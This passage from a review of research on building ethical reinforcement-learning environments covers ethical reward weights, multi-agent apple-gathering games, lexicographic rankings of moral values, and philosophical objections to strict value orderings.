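
After training with a simulated player, the chatbot asked most of its questions in the game's menus. It also got valid answers to a larger share of its questions than a chatbot trained only on the individual objective. This is encouraging, but the ethical objective included part of the individual one, because it penalised staying silent, which has more to do with running a good survey than with respect. The chatbot also cannot avoid every penalty, because even an idle player may skip a question. No policy in this environment therefore meets the 2022 definition of an ethical policy, although one may meet the looser 2021 definition.

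### The objection to weighted sums

Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues had already criticised weighted sums in *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem* (2018). According to Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, the objection was that what the agent learns depends heavily on the relative scale of its individual rewards. In the Public Civility Game, for example, a weight of 0.71 would no longer deter the Unethical policy if the individual rewards were ten times as large. Rodriguez-Soto's group deals with this by calculating the weight from the rewards, which would raise the threshold to 7. The method works as long as those rewards do not change later.

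Another weakness of weighted sums is that some reasonable compromises are not optimal for any weight. Suppose three policies have individual and ethical totals of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). The selfish policy is optimal when the ethical weight is below 1, and the fully ethical policy is optimal when it is above 1. No weight makes the compromise optimal, so it is not on the convex hull.

This does not affect Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues' method, because they prove that ethical-optimal policies are always on the hull. These policies have the highest ethical total, so they maximise the weighted sum once the ethical weight is large enough. A weighted sum is adequate here because the researchers never want a compromise. A designer who would accept slightly less civility for a much faster delivery might find that no weight produces that trade-off.

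### Reasons and reputation

An agent in an ethical environment behaves well because it is rewarded for doing so. Lisa Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, instead proposes agents that work out their obligations from reasons. These agents learn from feedback on individual cases which facts create which obligations, then pursue their tasks within those obligations.

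By that standard, the agent in the Public Civility Game does the right thing for the wrong reason. It uses the bin because 2.294 is more than 2.27, and it has not learned that flying garbage hurts people. Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors could answer that they never assumed that agents care, and that their norms are written down where people can inspect them. But only the designer has those norms, so their agent, like the ones they criticise for being trained on human behaviour, has no explicit norms to reason with.

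Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) keep the idea of adjusting rewards but drop the fixed weight. Their method, HAVA, monitors how well an agent complies with written rules and with unwritten social norms learned from data. It summarises this record as a number, the agent's reputation, and uses it to weigh the agent's rewards. An agent with a bad record therefore gains less from doing its task well. In the Public Civility Game, by contrast, hitting someone carries the same penalty whatever the agent has done before. Varys and colleagues tested HAVA on a traffic problem with a continuous range of states, among other problems, whereas the theorem behind the ethical weight covers only finite environments.

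## From one learner and one value to many, 2022–2026

The weight calculated for the Public Civility Game is valid as long as the second agent follows a fixed rule. If that agent also learns, its behaviour keeps changing, and so does the best reply to it. An agent can hurry past the garbage if its neighbour always clears it, but faces a different choice if the neighbour is careless, so a weight that works with one neighbour may be too small with another.

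A Nash equilibrium is a weak target for the designer because each of its policies is best only against the others, so agents that learn at the same time may never reach it. A dominant policy is best whatever the other agents do. If every agent has one, these policies form a dominant equilibrium, and each agent can find its own policy without considering the others. Incivility was the dominant choice in the original Public Civility Game, and Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors want ethical behaviour to be dominant instead.

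### One weight for several agents

In 2023 they published a process for doing this. Each agent has an individual reward, and all agents get the same ethical reward for the same action. The process twice splits the problem into one problem per agent.

The designer first finds the joint policy that the agents should learn. To do this, the designer fixes an arbitrary behaviour, such as standing still, for all agents but one, which leaves an ordinary two-objective problem for the remaining agent. The solution to that problem is the agent's ethical-optimal policy. The designer repeats this for each agent and combines the resulting policies.

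To find the weight, the designer again varies one agent's policy at a time, but now fixes the others at their ethical policies. The single-agent method gives the weight each agent needs, and the designer uses the largest of these weights for all agents.

The theorem behind the process assumes that every agent has a policy that collects the most ethical reward whatever the others do. That policy must also collect the most individual reward among the policies that achieve this, again whatever the others do. If every agent has such a policy, some weight makes these policies a dominant equilibrium. The proof extends the single-agent argument.

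This is a demanding assumption. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and a norm prohibits collisions. Keeping left is safe only if the other car also keeps left, so neither driver has a policy that is best whatever the other does. The theorem doesn't cover problems like this, where behaving well requires coordinating with others.

The calculation also relies on the assumption that a weight large enough when the other agents behave ethically is large enough however they behave. This assumption is meant for tasks that some of the agents can complete for everyone, such as saving a child who has fallen into a shallow pond, where one rescuer is enough. In such tasks, an agent is most tempted to leave the job to others when they are already willing to do it, so a weight that overcomes the temptation then will also work in other cases. If helping is hardest when nobody else helps, the calculated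 weight may be too small, although the theorem still guarantees that a large enough one exists.

### The Ethical Gathering Game

The authors tested the process on a game in which two agents gather apples on a 4-by-3 grid. Apples grow in three of the cells. When one of these cells holds no apple or agent, it has a 5% chance of growing a new apple at each step. Each agent needs 10 apples to survive, and when both reach the same apple, the more efficient agent always gets it. Either agent can put apples into a donation box or take them out.

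| Type of reward | Event | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | Each step with fewer than 10 apples | −1 |
| Individual | Gathering an apple | +1 |
| Individual | Donating an apple | −1 |
| Normative | Taking from the box with 10 apples or more | −1 |
| Evaluative | Donating with more than 10 apples, if the box has room | +0.7 |

With a box that holds five apples, the less efficient agent needs an ethical weight of 2.6 and the other needs 1.6, so both get 2.6. The weight is 2.2 for a box that holds one apple and 1.9 for a box that holds 15.

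Each agent learned separately with Q-learning. The researchers then ran 50 simulations of 400 steps for each version of the game. About 40 apples grew in each simulation, enough for both agents. Without ethical rewards, the less efficient agent failed to survive in 60% of the simulations. With ethical rewards, both survived every time, even when the box could hold only one apple. The efficient agent secured its own 10 apples, donated until the box was full and then went back to gathering. The other agent took donations until it had enough and later made some of its own. The two agents' holdings were more equal when the box was larger.

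This is better evidence than a high ethical score would be, because keeping the other agent alive earns no ethical points. The other agent survived as a result of the donations, which the designer did reward.

However, the game doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. An agent with plenty of apples can take one from a full box, losing 1 point, and put it back at the next step, gaining 0.7. An agent that repeats this gets more praise than one that leaves the box alone, but it keeps breaking the norm. So no policy is best for both norms and praise.

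With the authors' numbers this does no harm, because each round trip loses more than it gains. But they also write that the scale of the rewards doesn't matter, and that 2.34 points for a donation would lead to the same behaviour. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.8, so a round trip would then earn −1 + 0.8 × 2.34 = 0.87 ethical points. Because the search for the most ethical policy adds penalties and praise together, it would select an agent that keeps taking from the box to refill it.

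### Larger maps without the guarantee

The exact process is too slow for large environments, and it assumes that every agent sees everything. In *An approximate process for designing ethical environments with multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Mayoral Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2024) replaced the exact calculations with deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks learn the policies. They used two maps, a 16 by 16 grid with three agents and a 16 by 32 grid with five. The larger map is the same size as the original gathering game. Each agent sees only the 9 by 9 cells around it. Each needs 15 apples, but the inefficient agents often fail to pick up an apple they reach.

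The designer first trains the agents with a large ethical weight, here 10, and keeps the result as a reference for ethical behaviour. The designer then trains them with a weight of zero and calculates the weight at which the two sets of policies tie. On the larger map, one efficient agent had an individual total of −164.65 and an ethical total of 15.33 in the reference. With a weight of zero, its totals were −125.33 and −0.28. Behaving ethically therefore lowered its individual total by 39.32 and raised its ethical total by 15.61, so the tie comes at a weight of 39.32/15.61, or about 2.5. The designer takes the highest tie weight among the agents, adds a little and trains again, repeating this until the agents match the reference. Both maps needed only one round, which gave weights of 2.8 for the smaller map and 2.6 for the larger.

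Mayoral Macau and colleagues compared the agents' ethical totals with the reference and counted unethical actions over 1,000 simulations of 500 steps. With a weight of zero, the agents did not all survive in any simulation. With the calculated weights, all of them survived every time and none took an unethical action. The donation box was full at the end of every simulation on the smaller map and 95% of those on the larger one.

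With deep learning, the method is no longer guaranteed to find an equilibrium, so the researchers aim for an approximate one, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount ε by changing its policy. They don't calculate ε for either map. The reference policy also comes from deep learning, so agents that match it are only as ethical as that policy. Counting unethical actions is a useful separate check, but it would miss an agent that breaks no norm yet donates less than it could.

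They still want to change the original environment as little as possible, and they give two more reasons for keeping the weight small. Rewards may cost the designer something in practice, and very large ones make deep learning unstable and can lead agents to neglect their own goals. Their results fit the concern about neglected goals. With a weight of 2.6 rather than 10, all five agents on the larger map did better on their individual objective, and their ethical totals were about the same or slightly higher.

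### When several objectives have a best policy

A designer who uses several moral values has to specify how to combine them. Multi-objective learning usually does this with a utility function, which turns the totals for all objectives into one number. The simplest is a weighted sum, but with other functions there may be no best policy for the agent.

Suppose an agent can follow a selfish policy worth 10 individual points, an ethical policy worth 10 ethical points, or any random mixture of the two. Its utility equals its individual total if it has earned any ethical reward, and zero otherwise. Following the ethical policy 1% of the time is better than 2%, and 0.1% is better still, but never following it gives zero utility, so no choice is optimal.

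In *An Analytical Study of Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Rodriguez-Soto, Rodriguez-Aguilar and Lopez-Sanchez study which utility functions have an optimal policy and which preferences a utility function can express, two questions they say earlier research had left open. They characterise the families of preferences and utility functions for which an optimal policy is guaranteed to exist, and propose that the field focus on these. Rodriguez-Soto continued this theoretical work as sole author in *Optimising Utility Functions in Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026).

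### Ranked values

The group chose a strict ranking for moral values. Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) set out the theorems and the algorithm in a workshop paper, *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues published the full method in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026. The 2026 paper's title replaces "guaranteeing" with "provably incentivising", which is more accurate because the theorems concern which policies are optimal, not what every learner will find.

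Both versions again use a single learner. The agent's own goal becomes one of the values, called achievement, and at least one other value must rank above it. The agent ranks policies lexicographically, comparing them first by the most important value and using each later value only to break ties. The table adapts an example from the workshop paper and adds the last column.

| Action | First value | Second value | Third value | Sum with weights 100, 10, 1 | Sum with weights 4, 3, 1 | Sum with equal weights |
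|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 3 | 843 | 47 | 15 |
| B | 8 | 1 | −2 | 808 | 33 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 3 | 253 | 26 | 10 |
| D | −1 | 5 | 4 | −46 | 15 | 8 |

A and B tie on the first value, and A wins on the second. All three sets of weights make A the best action. The authors prove that suitable weights exist for any ranking in a finite environment. They start with the two lowest-ranked values, where the argument about a single ethical weight applies. They then treat the weighted sum of these as one objective, add the next value up, and repeat until they reach the highest.

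To find the weights, the algorithm computes the convex hull, picks the highest-ranked policy on it, and solves a linear programme, a standard type of problem in which the goal and the constraints are weighted sums. The weight on achievement stays at 1. The other weights must be positive and give the chosen policy a higher merged total than every other policy on the hull. Among the weights that meet these conditions, the programme looks for those that give the chosen policy the smallest merged total, because the authors assume that the designer pays for the rewards.

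### The driving example

In the workshop version, a car has to reach its destination on a small map with pedestrians and bumpy areas. Safety ranks first, comfort second and achievement last. The car gets 14 points for arriving and loses 1 for each step that doesn't get it there. It loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bump. Pedestrians choose at random between two crossings and sometimes pause, so their movements aren't fully predictable.

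The hull contains 14 policies. The ethical policy scores 6 for achievement and 0 for both safety and comfort, meaning no collisions and no bumps. A car that optimises only for arriving scores 10 for achievement but is penalised on both safety and comfort. The linear programme returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for safety and 0.55 for comfort. A car trained with Q-learning on the merged reward learned the ethical policy.

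The example tests the ranking only mildly, because one policy fully satisfies both safety and comfort and would be chosen whichever of the two came first. In the 2026 article, however, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues report that the car's behaviour does change with the order of the values.

The weights also penalize hitting a pedestrian less than driving over two bumps, even though safety ranks first. The workshop paper lists safety and comfort in an inconsistent order, so either could have the weight of 0.55. Depending on which does, the car loses 5.5 merged points for the collision and 15 for the two bumps, or 7.5 and 11. A car that has not quite learned the best policy could therefore choose a route with one collision over a similar route with two bumps.

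*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks* (2024) explains why this can happen. It proves more generally that a single reward function of the usual kind cannot express a lexicographic objective, except in a few degenerate cases. This is compatible with the theorem about weights, because a merged reward can give the same best policy as the ranking but order the other policies differently. With equal weights in the table, for example, A is still the best action, but B falls from second place to last.

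In the driving example, the designer could reduce the danger by making the penalty for collisions much larger. The ethical policy incurs no penalties, so its merged total would still be 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, and nothing in the linear programme favours a small penalty.

### The cost of more values

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues measured computing time in artificial mazes with two to nine values, each adding a dimension. With seven positions along each dimension, the average times were as follows.

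| Values | States | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,401 | 6 seconds |
| 5 | 16,807 | 49 seconds |
| 6 | 117,649 | 12 minutes |
| 7 | 823,543 | 4.8 hours |

Much of this increase comes from the larger mazes. Going from four values to seven multiplies the number of states by 343 and the time by about 3,000, so the time per state grows about ninefold. Almost all mazes with more than seven values took over ten hours. The value of achievement comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, and using the full list could be impractical even in a fairly small environment.

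Computing the hull takes nearly all of the algorithm's running time. If a society changes its ranking, the algorithm can reuse the hull and repeat only the last two steps, which took about a hundredth of a second with seven values.

### Is a strict ranking the right model?

Knoks and Slavkovik (2026), in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, assess the approach against metanormative theory, the branch of philosophy that studies what morality, self-interest and other sources of norms have in common. They think it fits the theory better than two other approaches they examine. Separate reward functions can represent different moral reasons for an action, which a single moral score hides.

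Their main objection is that a fixed ranking gives each reason the same relative importance in every situation. They use Peter Singer's example of someone who can either save a drowning child or keep a promise to meet a friend for dinner. The child's welfare comes first in this case, but most philosophers would expect the order to reverse in some others. If a child's welfare always ranked above promises, a grazed knee would justify breaking any promise. A designer could separate saving lives from minor help and rank promises between them, but each distinction adds a value, and the computing time grows quickly.

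Small risks are a further problem for strict rankings. The car in the example can avoid collisions entirely, so it can also consider comfort and speed. On a real street, every trip carries some risk of hitting someone, while a parked car carries almost none. With safety strictly first, the best policy would be to stay parked. People accept a tiny risk for a large enough benefit, but under a lexicographic ordering no benefit can justify any added risk.

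Knoks and Slavkovik also object to treating achievement as a moral value, since an agent's pursuit of its own goal is a matter of self-interest. If achievement ranks last, the agent pursues its goal within the limits of morality. But the method also allows achievement to rank above some moral values, and then, they argue, designers would sometimes be training the agent to act immorally. How serious this is depends on which values rank below achievement. Few people would call a car immoral for taking a bumpy road to arrive on time, but they might if it lied to do so.

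One way to avoid a ranking is to show people the options. Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir (2025), in *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, compute protocols for organisations such as fire departments. A protocol specifies how strongly each action is recommended in each situation. The researchers keep every protocol that is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no alternative serves one value better without serving another worse, and let the organisation's decision-makers choose. People can then judge how much serving one value would set back the others in a particular case before committing to it. They may also choose a compromise that a learner could not be taught with any fixed weights.

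### Learning value systems from people

All of these methods need someone to specify what each value rewards. In 2026, researchers tried to learn this from people, along with the ranking, because surveys of values need too much human supervision to work on a large scale. One method uses demonstrations and people's preferences between courses of action to infer what each value means in practice and how much weight a person gives it. Its developers tested it in two simulated settings. A related method looks for groups within a society and learns a shared account of what each value requires and a separate value system for each group.

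This would save designers much of the specification work, but people's habits may not be ethical, an objection Rodríguez-Aguilar and his co-authors raised against learning ethics from conduct. Behaviour is also ambiguous. A driver who slows down at every crossing may care about pedestrians or fear a fine, and the two motives would lead to different behaviour on a street without cameras.

Learning a value system for each group avoids the single consensus that Lera-Leri and colleagues compute, and a designer could use the hull to find weights for each group's ranking quickly. That would be enough for a personal assistant, but cars that share a street affect people from every group, so their designer would still have to choose one group's ranking or find a compromise.
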